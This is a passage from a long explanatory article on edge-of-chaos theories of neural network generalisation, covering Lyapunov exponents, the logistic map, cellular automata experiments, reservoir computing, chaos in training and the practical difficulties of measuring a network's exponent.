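# Edge-of-chaos theories of generalisation in neural networks and the Lyapunov exponent of the input-to-output map

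## What are order, chaos and the edge of chaos in a neural network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Edge-of-chaos theories, which come from statistical physics, concern how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the input. Small differences between inputs die out as they pass through an ordered network and grow as they pass through a chaotic one. According to these theories, networks compute, train or generalise best at the boundary between order and chaos, called the edge of chaos. Generalising means performing well on data not used in training.

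Some researchers locate the boundary between order and chaos using the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny difference grows or shrinks per step. It is negative in order, positive in chaos and zero at the edge. In *Generative AI for fast and accurate statistical computation of fluids*, Molinaro, Lanthaler and colleagues (2024) claim that networks perform and generalise best when the exponent of their input-to-output map, the function a network computes with its adjustable numbers fixed, is about zero. They treat this as equivalent to a Lipschitz constant, or maximum stretch, of about one. The claim is a side remark, one of three reasons they offer for why networks struggle to imitate turbulent flows. They credit it to Feng, Zhang and Lai (2020), who followed image-recognition networks through training in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*. Whether the claim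 is true depends largely on how its terms are defined.

### A layered network and its training

The plainest deep network, the multi-layer perceptron, is a stack of layers, and each layer is a list of numbers. The input is the bottom layer. To compute a number in any higher layer, the network multiplies every number in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through an activation function, which is a fixed curve with a bend in it. Common choices are tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Without the bend, a stack of any depth could do no more than a single layer. In symbols, with xₖ for the list of numbers in layer k:

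xₖ = g(Wₖ xₖ₋₁ − θₖ)

The matrix Wₖ holds the weights, θₖ holds the thresholds and g is the activation function.

The weights usually start as random numbers, and training then adjusts them on examples with known answers. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong the network's answers are, and gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In a toy problem from *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) took 40,000 points in a plane, in two classes separated by a circle. They trained networks on 90 per cent of the points and kept the rest for testing. The networks put at least 98 per cent of points in the right class.

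The test loss is the loss on the points kept back from training. It matters because a network can lower its training loss by fitting accidental features of its training examples. When the training loss keeps falling while the test loss starts to rise, the network is overfitting. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the two sets. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good network, since one that guesses at random has no gap but a very high test loss.

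### Layers as time steps

A dynamical system is a rule that takes the present state of something and gives its state one step later. Some rules are chaotic, meaning that two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially fast even though the rule involves no randomness. A deep network can be treated as a dynamical system whose state is the list of numbers in a layer. Storm and colleagues write that the layer index "plays the role of time".

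Order and chaos describe what happens to a small difference between two inputs, such as a photograph and a copy with one pixel slightly brighter, as they pass through a network's layers. Each layer turns each input into a list of numbers. If the two lists become more alike from layer to layer, the network is in the ordered phase, and by the top layer it has lost the difference. If they grow further apart, the network is in the chaotic phase, and the brighter pixel may end up changing everything. *Neuroevolution on the Edge of Chaos* (2017) describes the edge of chaos as the case where the two states tend to keep the same distance from each other.

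The analogy is imperfect. Storm and colleagues point out that each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and that layers can differ in width, so the size of the state can change too. A network also stops after a fixed number of layers, while chaos in the strict sense is a long-run property. *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* (2024) treats the input as the starting state and the output after a given number of layers as the later state, which gives a finite-time exponent. Other papers, including *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021), repeatedly feed the output back in as a new input and measure an asymptotic exponent. The 2021 paper stresses that the two exponents are different, since the response over a single pass depends on the input.

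### Jacobian, singular value, exponent and Lipschitz constant

Nudge an input by a tiny amount δ₀. After L layers the nudge has become another small change, δ. For small enough nudges the relation between them is linear:

δ = J δ₀

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every number in layer L with respect to every number in the input. The chain rule turns the Jacobian of a stack into a product over its layers. For three layers,

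J = D₃W₃ · D₂W₂ · D₁W₁

where each W is a weight matrix and each D is a diagonal matrix of activation-function slopes. The slopes depend on the numbers passing through the layer, so two photographs sent through the same network generally have different Jacobians.

A matrix stretches some directions more than others. All the nudges of one tiny length around an input form a sphere, and the Jacobian turns this sphere into an ellipsoid. The singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes divided by the radius of the sphere. A Jacobian with singular values 2 and 0.5 doubles a nudge in one direction and halves a nudge at right angles to it. The largest singular value, Λ, is therefore the strongest stretch available at that input, and it fixes the finite-time exponent:

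λ = (1/L) ln Λ, or equivalently Λ = e^(λL)

Molinaro et al. and Feng et al. also write the exponent for one particular nudge, as (1/T) ln(|δ|/|δ₀|), where |δ₀| is the nudge's initial size and |δ| is its size after T steps. The two versions usually agree over many steps, because almost any nudge has some component along the most stretched direction, and that component comes to dominate. They can differ over a few layers.

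The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number K for which

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K |a − b|

holds for every pair of inputs a and b. For a smooth map it is the largest value that Λ takes at any input whatever. The exponent describes the stretch at one input, or an average over many, and the Lipschitz constant describes the worst case.

### A worked example: the logistic map

The logistic map is small enough to work through by hand, and Feng and colleagues use it as their own low-dimensional illustration. Its state is one number between 0 and 1, and it has one setting, r, between 0 and 4. Each step replaces x by

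r x(1 − x)

The Jacobian of one step is a single number, the slope r(1 − 2x). Each step multiplies a small gap between two states by the slope at the current x. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the exponent is the long-run average of ln|r(1 − 2x)| along the sequence of states.

At r = 2.8 the state settles at 1 − 1/r, about 0.643. Strogatz's *One-Dimensional Maps* derives the slope there as 2 − r, which is −0.8. Near this resting point, each step shrinks the gap between the state and the point to about 80 per cent of its size and flips its sign. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.8, about −0.22. Two states near the resting point that start 0.01 apart are only about 0.001 apart ten steps later.

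At r = 3.2 the state alternates between roughly 0.513 and 0.799. The slope is about −0.08 at the lower value and −1.92 at the upper one, so one step almost doubles the gap between two nearby states and the next cuts it to a twelfth. Over the two steps the gap is multiplied by 4 + 2r − r² = 0.16. The exponent is half of ln 0.16, about −0.92, so the map is firmly ordered even though every other step widens the gap.

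Raising r further doubles the length of the cycle repeatedly. Kartofelev (2023), in *Lecture 10*, lists a cycle of four from r ≈ 3.449, of eight from 3.544 and of sixteen from 3.564. The doublings come closer together and reach their limit at r ≈ 3.569946, the onset of chaos, where the exponent is zero. At r = 4 the exponent is ln 2, about 0.69, for all but a countable set of starting values, so a small gap between two sequences doubles per step on average. Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, proves this value by relabelling the states so that the map becomes one whose slope is 2 or −2 everywhere. Knill also starts two sequences 10⁻¹⁶ apart, roughly the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, and the gap reaches order 1 after about 53 steps.

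| r | Long-run behaviour | Exponent | Average factor per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | settles on one value | −0.22 | 0.8 |
| 3.2 | alternates between two values | −0.92 | 0.4 |
| ≈ 3.57 | onset of chaos | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | chaotic | +0.69 | 2 |

A system can have a zero Lyapunov exponent without being at the edge of chaos. In the logistic map, the exponent is also zero at r = 3 and r ≈ 3.449, where one regular cycle gives way to a longer one. Caltech's *One Dimensional Maps* describes these bifurcation points as the places where an orbit just becomes unstable, and puts the onset of chaos where the exponent first becomes positive. Some values of r beyond the onset are not chaotic. For example, a stable cycle of three appears near r = 3.83, and the exponent becomes negative again.

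The logistic map also shows why an exponent of zero and a Lipschitz constant of one are different conditions. Its steepest slope is r, at x = 0. At r = 2.8 the map is ordered, but its Lipschitz constant is 2.8. At the onset of chaos the exponent is zero, yet the Lipschitz constant is about 3.57 for one step and about 336,000 for ten, because a state at 0 stays there and meets the steepest slope at every step. Hardly any sequence spends its time near 0, so that slope doesn't affect the average. Molinaro and colleagues equate the two quantities, which would require every input to be stretched by about the same amount.

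### What a small factor does over many layers

Suppose each layer of a network multiplies a small difference by 0.9. After ten layers 35 per cent of the difference remains, and after a hundred only about 0.003 per cent, which has practically no effect on the output. If each layer multiplies the difference by 1.1 instead, it grows 2.6 times over ten layers and about 14,000 times over a hundred. The exponents for these two factors are −0.105 and +0.095, which both look close to zero.

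Whether an exponent counts as close to zero therefore depends on depth. A network of 100 layers keeps its total stretch between one tenth and ten only if its exponent lies between −0.023 and +0.023. For a ten-layer network, the range is ten times as wide, from −0.23 to +0.23. An exponent of 0.05 means a total stretch of about 1.6 in a ten-layer network and about 150 in a hundred-layer one, so a report of an exponent near zero is of little use without the number of layers.

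### Three claims about the edge

Writers on the subject often treat several different claims as one. Molinaro and colleagues write in their main text that trained networks operate at the edge of chaos, and in their supplement that networks learn and generalise well there. Good evidence for one of these claims may not support the other.

The claim about initialisation is that networks should begin training at the edge of chaos, with the spread of their random weights chosen so that differences between inputs neither fade nor explode through the layers. This claim is about whether a deep network trains at all, and a network that starts at the edge and trains smoothly could still generalise badly. Storm and colleagues connect negative exponents at the start of training with weight updates too small to make quick progress, and large positive exponents with unstable training.

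The training claim is that gradient descent brings networks to the edge of chaos wherever they start. It can be tested by measuring the Lyapunov exponent during training. Even if every network measured ended up at the edge, this would not show that a network held elsewhere would perform worse, since training might reach the edge as a by-product of fitting the data.

The generalisation claim is that test loss is lowest when the exponent is near zero. Molinaro and colleagues' statements about optimal performance depend on this claim. It is the hardest of the three to test because a network's weights, exponent and test loss all change at once during training. If the exponent climbs steadily through zero while the test loss falls and then rises, the test loss can reach its minimum close to when the exponent crosses zero without either causing the other. A convincing test has to vary the exponent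 separately, across networks that fit their training data about equally well, and check whether the test loss gets worse on both sides of zero.

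## Why was computation expected to be best at the edge of chaos?

The idea predates deep learning. It took shape in the 1980s, when several researchers asked what a physical system needs to compute at all and tried out their answers on cellular automata. Others later applied it to randomly connected neural networks, where the evidence for it is better but depends heavily on the task.

### Cellular automata and Langton's lambda

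A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At every time step, a fixed table gives each cell a new state based on its own state and its neighbours' states. With two states and one neighbour on each side, the table has eight entries. Stephen Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their behaviour. Class 1 automata settle into a uniform pattern, class 2 automata settle into a fixed or repeating one, and class 3 automata become chaotic. Class 4 automata produce complicated local structures that can last a very long time, and Wolfram speculated that they could run any program.

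Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, looked for where class 4 automata lie between order and chaos. He used a number he called lambda to move from one to the other. One state counts as "quiescent", or off, and lambda is the fraction of entries in the automaton's rule table that lead to any other state. It can be calculated from the table without running the automaton. Langton's lambda isn't the Lyapunov exponent, although both are usually written with the same Greek letter.

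In one demonstration Langton used a ring of 128 cells with four states each, started it at random, and raised lambda step by step.

| Lambda | What the ring does | Time steps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | goes quiet | 3 or 4 |
| 0.20 | can settle into a repeating pattern | 7 to 10 |
| 0.40 | settles into longer repeating patterns | about 60 |
| 0.45 | moving structures travel and collide | almost 1,000 |
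| 0.50 | settles eventually | about 12,000 |
| 0.65 | becomes chaotic | about 10 |
| 0.75 | looks random | 1 |

Cellular automata are easy to predict at both ends of the range from order to chaos, and have long, complicated histories in between. Langton argued that a computer has to store information, transmit it and let stored and transmitted information interact. An ordered automaton can store information but can't transmit it. In a chaotic one, every change spreads and the information soon decays into noise. Langton saw both stationary patterns, which could act as memory, and moving ones, which could act as signals, only near the transition.

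He backed this up with a survey of about 10,000 rules on two-dimensional grids. For each rule he measured how random a cell's states were and how much a cell's state revealed about its state one step later. The second quantity peaked at an intermediate level of randomness.

Langton reported that the transition in his survey came at a different lambda for each family of rules, and that many families jumped straight from fairly ordered to fairly disordered behaviour. More importantly, none of the automata was given a task. Langton measured conditions that computation plausibly needs, and he called his wider interpretation a conjecture.

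### Packard's experiment and the attempt to repeat it

Norman Packard had already published the missing test in 1988. He evolved automata for a specific task using a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in a population and breeds new ones from them. The automaton starts from a row of 0s and 1s, and should turn every cell to 1 if more than half the cells start as 1, and to 0 otherwise. Each cell is affected by only three neighbours on either side, so information has to travel the length of the row before the cells can agree.

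Packard also estimated where the edge of chaos lay for automata of this kind by measuring how fast a small difference spreads along the row under randomly chosen rules. The average spreading rate was zero at low and high lambda and greatest in the middle, with transitions at about 0.25 and 0.80. After 100 generations, the rules he evolved clustered around 0.23 and 0.83. He concluded that evolution selects rules near the transition to chaos when a task demands complex computation.

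Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran an experiment similar to Packard's. They evolved populations of 100 rules for 100 generations, scored every rule on 300 random starting rows of 149 cells, and repeated this 30 times. Their rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57. Only 5 of their 3,000 final rules fell in the bands around the two transitions, compared with about two thirds of Packard's.

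They also showed why good rules for this task should have a lambda near one half. The task is symmetric, since swapping all the 0s and 1s in the starting row swaps the right answer. A rule with lambda well below one half has more table entries that produce 0s than 1s. It will therefore reduce the number of 1s in some rows that start with a majority of 1s, and may produce the wrong answer. A rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand has a lambda of exactly one half and scored about 0.98 on average, against 0.95 for the best evolved rule.

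That hand-designed rule is in the middle of the lambda range where the average random rule is chaotic, yet it settles down. Lambda only describes average behaviour, and individual rules with the same lambda vary a great deal. A parameter calculated from how a system is built can therefore place it in the chaotic range when its behaviour is orderly, which is a reason to measure a neural network's sensitivity directly.

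Mitchell and colleagues weren't certain why Packard's result differed, but they suspected his genetic algorithm. It mutated rules more heavily and regularly added new random ones, so it may never have converged on the best rules. In a companion paper, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, they called Packard's the only published experiment that directly linked lambda to computational ability. They added that their failure to reproduce it doesn't refute the general hypothesis. The failure does refute the stronger claim that any rule capable of complex computation must lie near the transition.

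"Computation" had several meanings in this debate. It could mean doing a useful task, as in Packard's experiment, or being able in principle to run any program. It could also mean the memory and structure in a system's behaviour, whether or not anyone has a use for them. The best early evidence for the edge concerned this last meaning. In *Computation at the Onset of Chaos*, Crutchfield and Young turned the motion of systems such as the logistic map into strings of 0s and 1s, then worked out the smallest machine that could describe the strings. A regular cycle needs only a small machine. So does the map at r = 4, whose string is as random as coin flips and takes no memory to describe. The size of the machine grows without limit at the onset of chaos. Behaviour is therefore richest at the edge in a rigorous sense, but it may not be useful for any task.

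### Chaos in random recurrent networks

Neural networks entered the story through physics. A recurrent network has connections that run in loops, so its activity at one moment feeds into the next. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers analysed a large network of this kind with random connections and no input. Each neuron has an activity level x, which decays by itself and receives signals from all the others:

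dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

The connection strengths Jᵢⱼ are random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N, where N is the number of neurons and g is the coupling strength.

The critical coupling is g = 1. When activity is close to zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the network is nearly linear. The random matrix J then amplifies patterns of activity at a rate of up to g, while decay removes activity at a rate of 1, so the most strongly amplified pattern changes at a net rate of g − 1. When g is below 1, this rate is the network's largest Lyapunov exponent, and because it is negative, any activity dies out. When g is above 1, the state of zero activity is unstable, and activity grows until the flattening of tanh limits it. In a very large network, the result is permanent chaotic fluctuation.

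Sompolinsky and colleagues calculated the largest exponent in the chaotic phase and left the full set of exponents, one per neuron, as an open problem. Clark (2026) solved it in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, working with the AI models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The number of directions in which small perturbations grow is proportional to the number of neurons, but in the continuous-time network the dimension of the chaotic activity stays below about a tenth of the number of neurons, however strong the coupling.

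Two later results make this edge harder to locate. With tanh neurons, the exponent rises gradually from zero once g passes 1. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) shows that chaos sets in abruptly when neurons respond less steeply to very weak signals than to slightly stronger ones. Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias calculated that a time-varying input suppresses chaos and pushes the transition to a considerably larger g (*Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, 2016). A network with g somewhat above 1 can therefore be chaotic without input but ordered while processing it.

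They also found an intermediate regime in which small differences often grow briefly but shrink in the long run, much as in the logistic map at r = 3.2. Their networks stored input sequences best in this regime, where the exponent is still negative.

### Reservoir computers

Reservoir computing turned these random networks into a practical tool. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, describe the method: a signal drives a recurrent network whose random connections never change, and training adjusts only the final layer, or readout. In the simplest version, known as an echo state network, the state of the reservoir and its output at time t are

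xₜ = tanh(W xₜ₋₁ + w uₜ) and yₜ = v · xₜ

where uₜ is the input, W and w are fixed random weights, and v holds the trained ones. Finding v is a linear regression, which takes far less computing than training the whole network.

Reservoirs are good for testing the edge-of-chaos idea because a researcher can set the exponent by scaling W up or down, and training the readout, unlike training a whole network, does not change it.

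Bertschinger and Natschläger published the best-known test in 2004. Their reservoirs consisted of threshold units, which are either on or off, and received a changing input. They calculated where the boundary between order and chaos lay for different connection statistics, then trained readouts to compute functions of recent inputs, such as whether the number of 1s among several recent bits was odd. Only networks near the boundary did well on the complex tasks.

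Boedecker and colleagues (2012) looked for the reason in echo state networks. They measured storage as the information a neuron's own past provides about its next state, and transmission as the information another neuron's current state adds to that. Both peaked close to the transition, consistent with Langton's argument about cellular automata.

Filip Matzner repeated both studies in *Neuroevolution on the Edge of Chaos*. He built reservoirs of 151 neurons, ten at each of about 146 settings of the weights' spread, and measured their memory capacity. He trained 300 readouts on each reservoir, each to reproduce the input from a different number of steps earlier, from 1 to 300. Memory capacity is the sum of the squared correlations between each readout's output and the true past input, each of which lies between 0 and 1. Memory capacity rose as the Lyapunov exponent approached zero from below,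 peaked at the edge, and dropped sharply just past it. Matzner's values were higher than those of Boedecker and colleagues, whose networks rarely exceeded 10, but the peak was in the same place.

Matzner then used an evolutionary algorithm to design the recurrent connections. The evolved networks performed better than the random ones and tended to stay on the ordered side of the edge of chaos, close to it.

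The readouts in these experiments were tested on stretches of input that they had not seen in training, so the results are about generalisation in a loose sense. They are less informative about the generalisation gap, because a strongly ordered reservoir forgets the inputs that the readout needs, and the readout therefore does badly on its training data too.

Legenstein and Maass (2007) simulated circuits of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses as real neurons do. They measured separately how well a circuit distinguishes different inputs and how far it treats noisy copies of one input as the same. Chaotic circuits distinguish inputs well but handle noisy copies poorly, because they amplify noise along with everything else, whereas ordered circuits do the reverse. A circuit needs enough of both abilities to perform well, so performance tends to peak between order and chaos. Legenstein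 and Maass found that the edge of chaos predicted the best settings quite well but not how circuits would perform at other settings, and they proposed their two measurements as a better guide.

The claim that networks generalise best at the edge of chaos depends on two requirements. A network must ignore irrelevant variation, which favours more order, but it must also tell apart the inputs that matter, which too much order makes harder.

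### Why memory favours the boundary

A reservoir retains an input for as long as that input still affects its state. When the exponent λ is negative, the effect fades over time steps, as it does over the layers of a deep network, and memory lasts roughly 1/|λ| steps. This is about 2 steps at an exponent of −0.5 and about 20 at −0.05, and it grows without limit as the exponent approaches zero from below. Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2017), in *Transition to chaos and short-term memory in driven random neural networks*, liken this to the "critical slowing down" seen in physics, where a disturbed material takes longer to recover the closer it is to a phase transition.

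Chaos doesn't extend the memory further, because it also amplifies even the smallest meaningless differences. Once such a difference has grown large, the same recent inputs can leave the reservoir in quite different states, so a readout fitted to one stretch of data fails on the next. This is why Matzner's memory scores collapsed so soon after the exponent turned positive.

The argument only applies if the task needs a long memory. Matzner's benchmarks all needed one. The first required exact recall, the second depended on the last 30 inputs, and the third required the share of recent inputs that had been negative. If a task depends only on the latest two or three inputs, the argument gives no reason to put the reservoir near the edge, and doing so may hurt because lingering traces of old inputs interfere. The argument also changes for a feedforward network that classifies one photograph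 at a time, because it has no past inputs to recall, though a very deep one does have to carry a signal through all its layers.

### Evidence against a universal optimum

In a 2020 paper, *Do reservoir computers work best at the edge of chaos?*, Thomas Carroll concluded that in general they don't. He gave two examples of reservoirs whose computational capacity falls as they approach the transition to chaos. In one, the reservoir stops following its input consistently before the transition, so its state is no longer a reliable function of the signal. In the other, the reservoir is poorly matched to the problem, and moving it closer to the transition doesn't help. Carroll also pointed out that many reservoirs never become chaotic and instead become unstable past a certain point.

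Carroll's two counterexamples show that computation is not always best at the edge of chaos, though they don't show how often the rule fails. The positive results come mostly from benchmarks that rely heavily on memory, and the counterexamples fit the view that the best setting depends on the task, as Mitchell and colleagues had found for cellular automata.

Toyoizumi and Abbott (2011) calculated how well a random recurrent network amplifies a weak input and accumulates it over time. Performance was best near the edge, but for neurons with a tanh-like response it fell much more slowly on the chaotic side than on the ordered side. Since hitting the edge exactly takes fine tuning, a network of such neurons that misses it would do better on the chaotic side.

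This need not contradict Matzner's sharp drop, because the two studies measured different things. Matzner's readouts had to reproduce exact past values from a reservoir of 151 neurons. Toyoizumi and Abbott studied how well a weak signal can be detected, and a readout that averages over many neurons can cancel much of the chaotic fluctuation.

Chaos may also help for a short time. In *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020), Keup and colleagues found that chaotic networks of on-off neurons spread different inputs apart, which makes them easier to classify if the readout acts early. Classification was best within about one activation per neuron, before noise had grown enough to offset the separation.

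### The brain, and language models trained on automata

Some neuroscientists think that the brain operates near a critical point. The usual starting point is Beggs and Plenz (2003), who recorded activity in slices of rat cortex. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (Stephenson and Macomber, 2026) reports that this activity spread in bursts, or avalanches, whose sizes followed a power law with an exponent of −3/2. Theory predicts this value when each active neuron sets off one other on average, which is the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that spreads. A network can be at this boundary without having a Lyapunov exponent of zero. The hypothesis has given the edge of chaos some biological appeal, but it isn't evidence about artificial networks.

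In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) used "edge of chaos" to describe the training data rather than the system doing the computing. They trained copies of the language model GPT-2 to predict cellular automata, one copy per rule. They then retrained only each model's input and output layers, keeping the rest frozen, and tested it on puzzles about coloured shapes and on predicting moves in chess games. Models trained on more complex automata tended to do better. The correlation between performance and the complexity of the data, measured by how hard the data is to compress, was 0.73 on the easy puzzles, 0.39 on the hard ones and 0.44 on chess.

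Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sweet spot between order and chaos. Their correlations mostly show that training on complex data gives better results than training on simple data. The evidence that performance declines at the chaotic end is weaker, and rests on particular chaotic rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, that gave poor results on the hard puzzles and chess. They also cite Mitchell and colleagues' 1993 study as finding that rules near the edge of chaos are more capable, but it found the opposite.

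Zhang and colleagues report the Lyapunov exponent of the automata that generated the training data. They did not measure how sensitive GPT-2 was to small changes in its input, and a model trained on data from the edge of chaos could itself be ordered or chaotic.

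## How is the Lyapunov exponent of a network measured?

A Lyapunov exponent describes a process that changes in steps, so measuring one for a neural network requires choosing what counts as a step. A step can be one layer that the input passes through, one pass of a network applied repeatedly to its own output, or one update to the weights during training. Researchers have reported chaos in all three processes, but only the first two show how a small change in the input affects the network.

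### Layers and repeated passes

If each layer counts as one time step, the measurement gives the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which Storm and colleagues mapped across the inputs of their toy problem. This exponent describes the network in ordinary use, where an input passes through each layer once.

Measuring the asymptotic exponent requires feeding a network's output back in as its input many times, so the output must have as many numbers as the input. Feng and colleagues had to redesign their networks because a classifier turns hundreds of pixels into a handful of scores. The pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, one of their datasets, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so they gave the last hidden layer 784 numbers. When measuring, they left out the output layer and fed those numbers back in as a picture. For networks that classify colour photographs, they added a stage that enlarges a late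 layer to the size of the input, which barely changed the accuracy.

After hundreds of passes, the state has little to do with the original photograph. This makes the exponent nearly independent of the starting photograph, which is convenient, but it also means that the exponent describes the network's response to states that never occur in use.

A network that forecasts a fluid is naturally applied repeatedly, with each forecast becoming the starting point for the next. Molinaro and colleagues let the T in their formula stand for either the depth of a network or the number of forecasting steps, so an exponent near zero could be a rate per layer or a rate per forecast. The two rates can be very different. If a 20-layer forecaster has an exponent of 0.05 per layer and the growth continues from pass to pass, its exponent is 1 per forecast, which means each forecast multiplies a small error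 by about 2.7.

### Chaos in the weights

Gradient descent changes the weights w by the rule

w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w)

where ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ(w) lists its slopes with respect to the weights, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Suppose that there is one weight and the loss is ½aw². The slope is then aw, and each update multiplies w by 1 − ηa. The weight moves towards the minimum at zero as long as the curvature a is below 2/η. Above that value, each update overshoots the minimum by more than the last one did. A step size of 0.1 therefore tolerates a curvature of up to 20. In a network with many weights, the curvature depends on the direction, and its largest value is called the sharpness.

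*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracked the sharpness of networks as they trained on their full training set at every update. The sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered there or just above. From then on the training loss fluctuated but kept falling over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability. The weights don't diverge, as they would in the one-weight example, because a network's loss isn't a perfect parabola.

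Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, looked for chaos in the training updates. They took a network with 83 parameters that sorts iris flowers into three species, made a copy with very slightly different starting weights, trained both in the same way, and tracked the distance between their weights. They found hints of both regular and chaotic behaviour, depending on the learning rate.

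Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, applied the method to a larger network that reads handwritten digits. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between nearly identical networks grew exponentially for about 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. The exponent, averaged over 50 starting points, was about 0.68 per epoch. It became positive somewhere between learning rates of 1 and 10. The network reached 90 per cent accuracy on test data in the fewest epochs at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to the rate at which almost every starting point led to chaos. This result concerns training speed and does not show which learning rate gives the best final network. In a follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), they compressed the roughly 50,000 weights at each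 epoch into a single number and recovered the same exponent from it.

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, connect chaotic training with generalisation. When each update uses a random batch of examples, the weights may keep moving within a bounded set instead of settling. Tuci and colleagues measure how much an update stretches or shrinks small differences in the weights in each direction, taking the worst case over the set. They use the logarithms of these factors to compute a "sharpness dimension". If the logarithms are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, the first three add up to 0.2 and the fourth would make the total negative, so the dimension is 3 plus 0.2/0.5, or 3.4. They prove an upper bound on the largest generalisation gap in the set, and the bound grows with this dimension.

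They also trained a small digit classifier at 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The sharpness dimension followed the generalisation gap more closely than the other measures they tried. The leading logarithm, the closest thing to a Lyapunov exponent in their framework, had only a weak negative correlation with the gap. The sharpness dimension had a similar advantage over ordinary sharpness in a GPT-2 with 124 million weights that they trained from scratch.

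Tuci and colleagues describe modern networks as operating at "the edge of chaos", but their theorem concerns the Jacobian of an update, so it does not support the claim about the input-to-output map. The Jacobian of an update is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The Jacobian of the input-to-output map holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs.

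A network with one weight shows that the stability of training need not determine how sensitive the network is to its input. The network multiplies its input x by w and trains on one example with the loss ½(wx − y)². The sharpness, which is the curvature of this loss, is x². If x = 1, the sharpness is 1 and the edge of stability is at a learning rate of η = 2 for any target y. Training sets w equal to y, so the trained network multiplies any difference between two inputs by y, which could be 3 or 0.1. Changing η also immediately changes the Jacobian of the training update but leaves the network's current outputs unchanged.

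The two kinds of sensitivity may still be correlated in practice. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, note that the matrix carrying an input difference forward through the layers is closely related to the one carrying error signals back to the weights. Testing this correlation would require measuring both sensitivities in the same networks. Jiménez-González and colleagues state that they did not consider the stability of the path from input to output.

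### The largest singular value through the layers

Researchers usually measure a finite-time exponent directly from its definition. They run one input through the network, build the Jacobian from the activation slopes recorded along the way, and divide the logarithm of its largest singular value by the number of layers. The main difficulty is the size of the Jacobian. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a Jacobian from the image to a layer of the same size has about 9 million entries, which is manageable. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the equivalent Jacobian has about 23 billion entries and takes up about 90 gigabytes. The calculation must also be repeated for every input.

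*Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* reduces the computation needed to find the largest singular value by using a randomised method that estimates only five singular values and keeps the largest. Power iteration avoids building the Jacobian. It passes a small perturbation forward through the linearised layers and then back, rescales it and repeats. The perturbation gradually turns towards the direction that the network stretches most.

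Even an exactly calculated exponent depends on choices made at the network's input and output. At the input, it depends on the units. A network that takes pixel values from 0 to 255 has a Jacobian 255 times smaller than the same network given the same image as values from 0 to 1. With ten layers, this lowers the exponent by 0.55. The difference would vanish only in an average over infinitely many layers. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) likewise warns that, in networks whose layers form a continuous flow, the starting point of the calculation can significantly change a finite-time exponent, though it hardly matters for an infinite-time one.

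A classifier's exponent depends on whether the measurement stops at the logits, which are the raw scores the last layer produces for each class, or at the probabilities calculated from them. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, derived the sensitivity at both stages for an ideal classifier that separates two bell-shaped clouds of points. If the centres of the clouds are 4 units apart and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1, then by their formulas, moving the input one unit towards the other cloud changes the logit by 4, wherever the input is. The probability changes at a rate of 1 per unit at the boundary between the classes, but only about 0.0013 per unit at the centre of a cloud. The classifier is therefore chaotic at the centre of a cloud if the measurement stops at the logit and strongly ordered there if it stops at the probability.

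The training loss also affects the measurement. Panahi and colleagues show that training a classifier with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss makes the logit most sensitive at the boundary and less so elsewhere, even though the two losses produce classifiers that divide the inputs in exactly the same way.

The measured exponent also depends on the network's depth and width. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) studies random networks whose gates randomly pass each number on or set it to zero, as a simplified model of ReLU. It proves that the finite-time exponent converges to a fixed limit as the number of layers L grows, with an average error that shrinks only in proportion to 1/L. The limit depends on the width. For layers of 100 numbers, and weights of the size that puts an infinitely wide ReLU network exactly at the edge of chaos,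 the paper's formula gives about −0.013 instead of 0. Over 100 layers, an exponent of −0.013 reduces a typical difference to less than a third of its size.

### Three estimators for repeated passes

Feng and colleagues used three methods to estimate the asymptotic exponent. Each pass through the network has its own Jacobian, an N × N matrix, where N is the number of input values.

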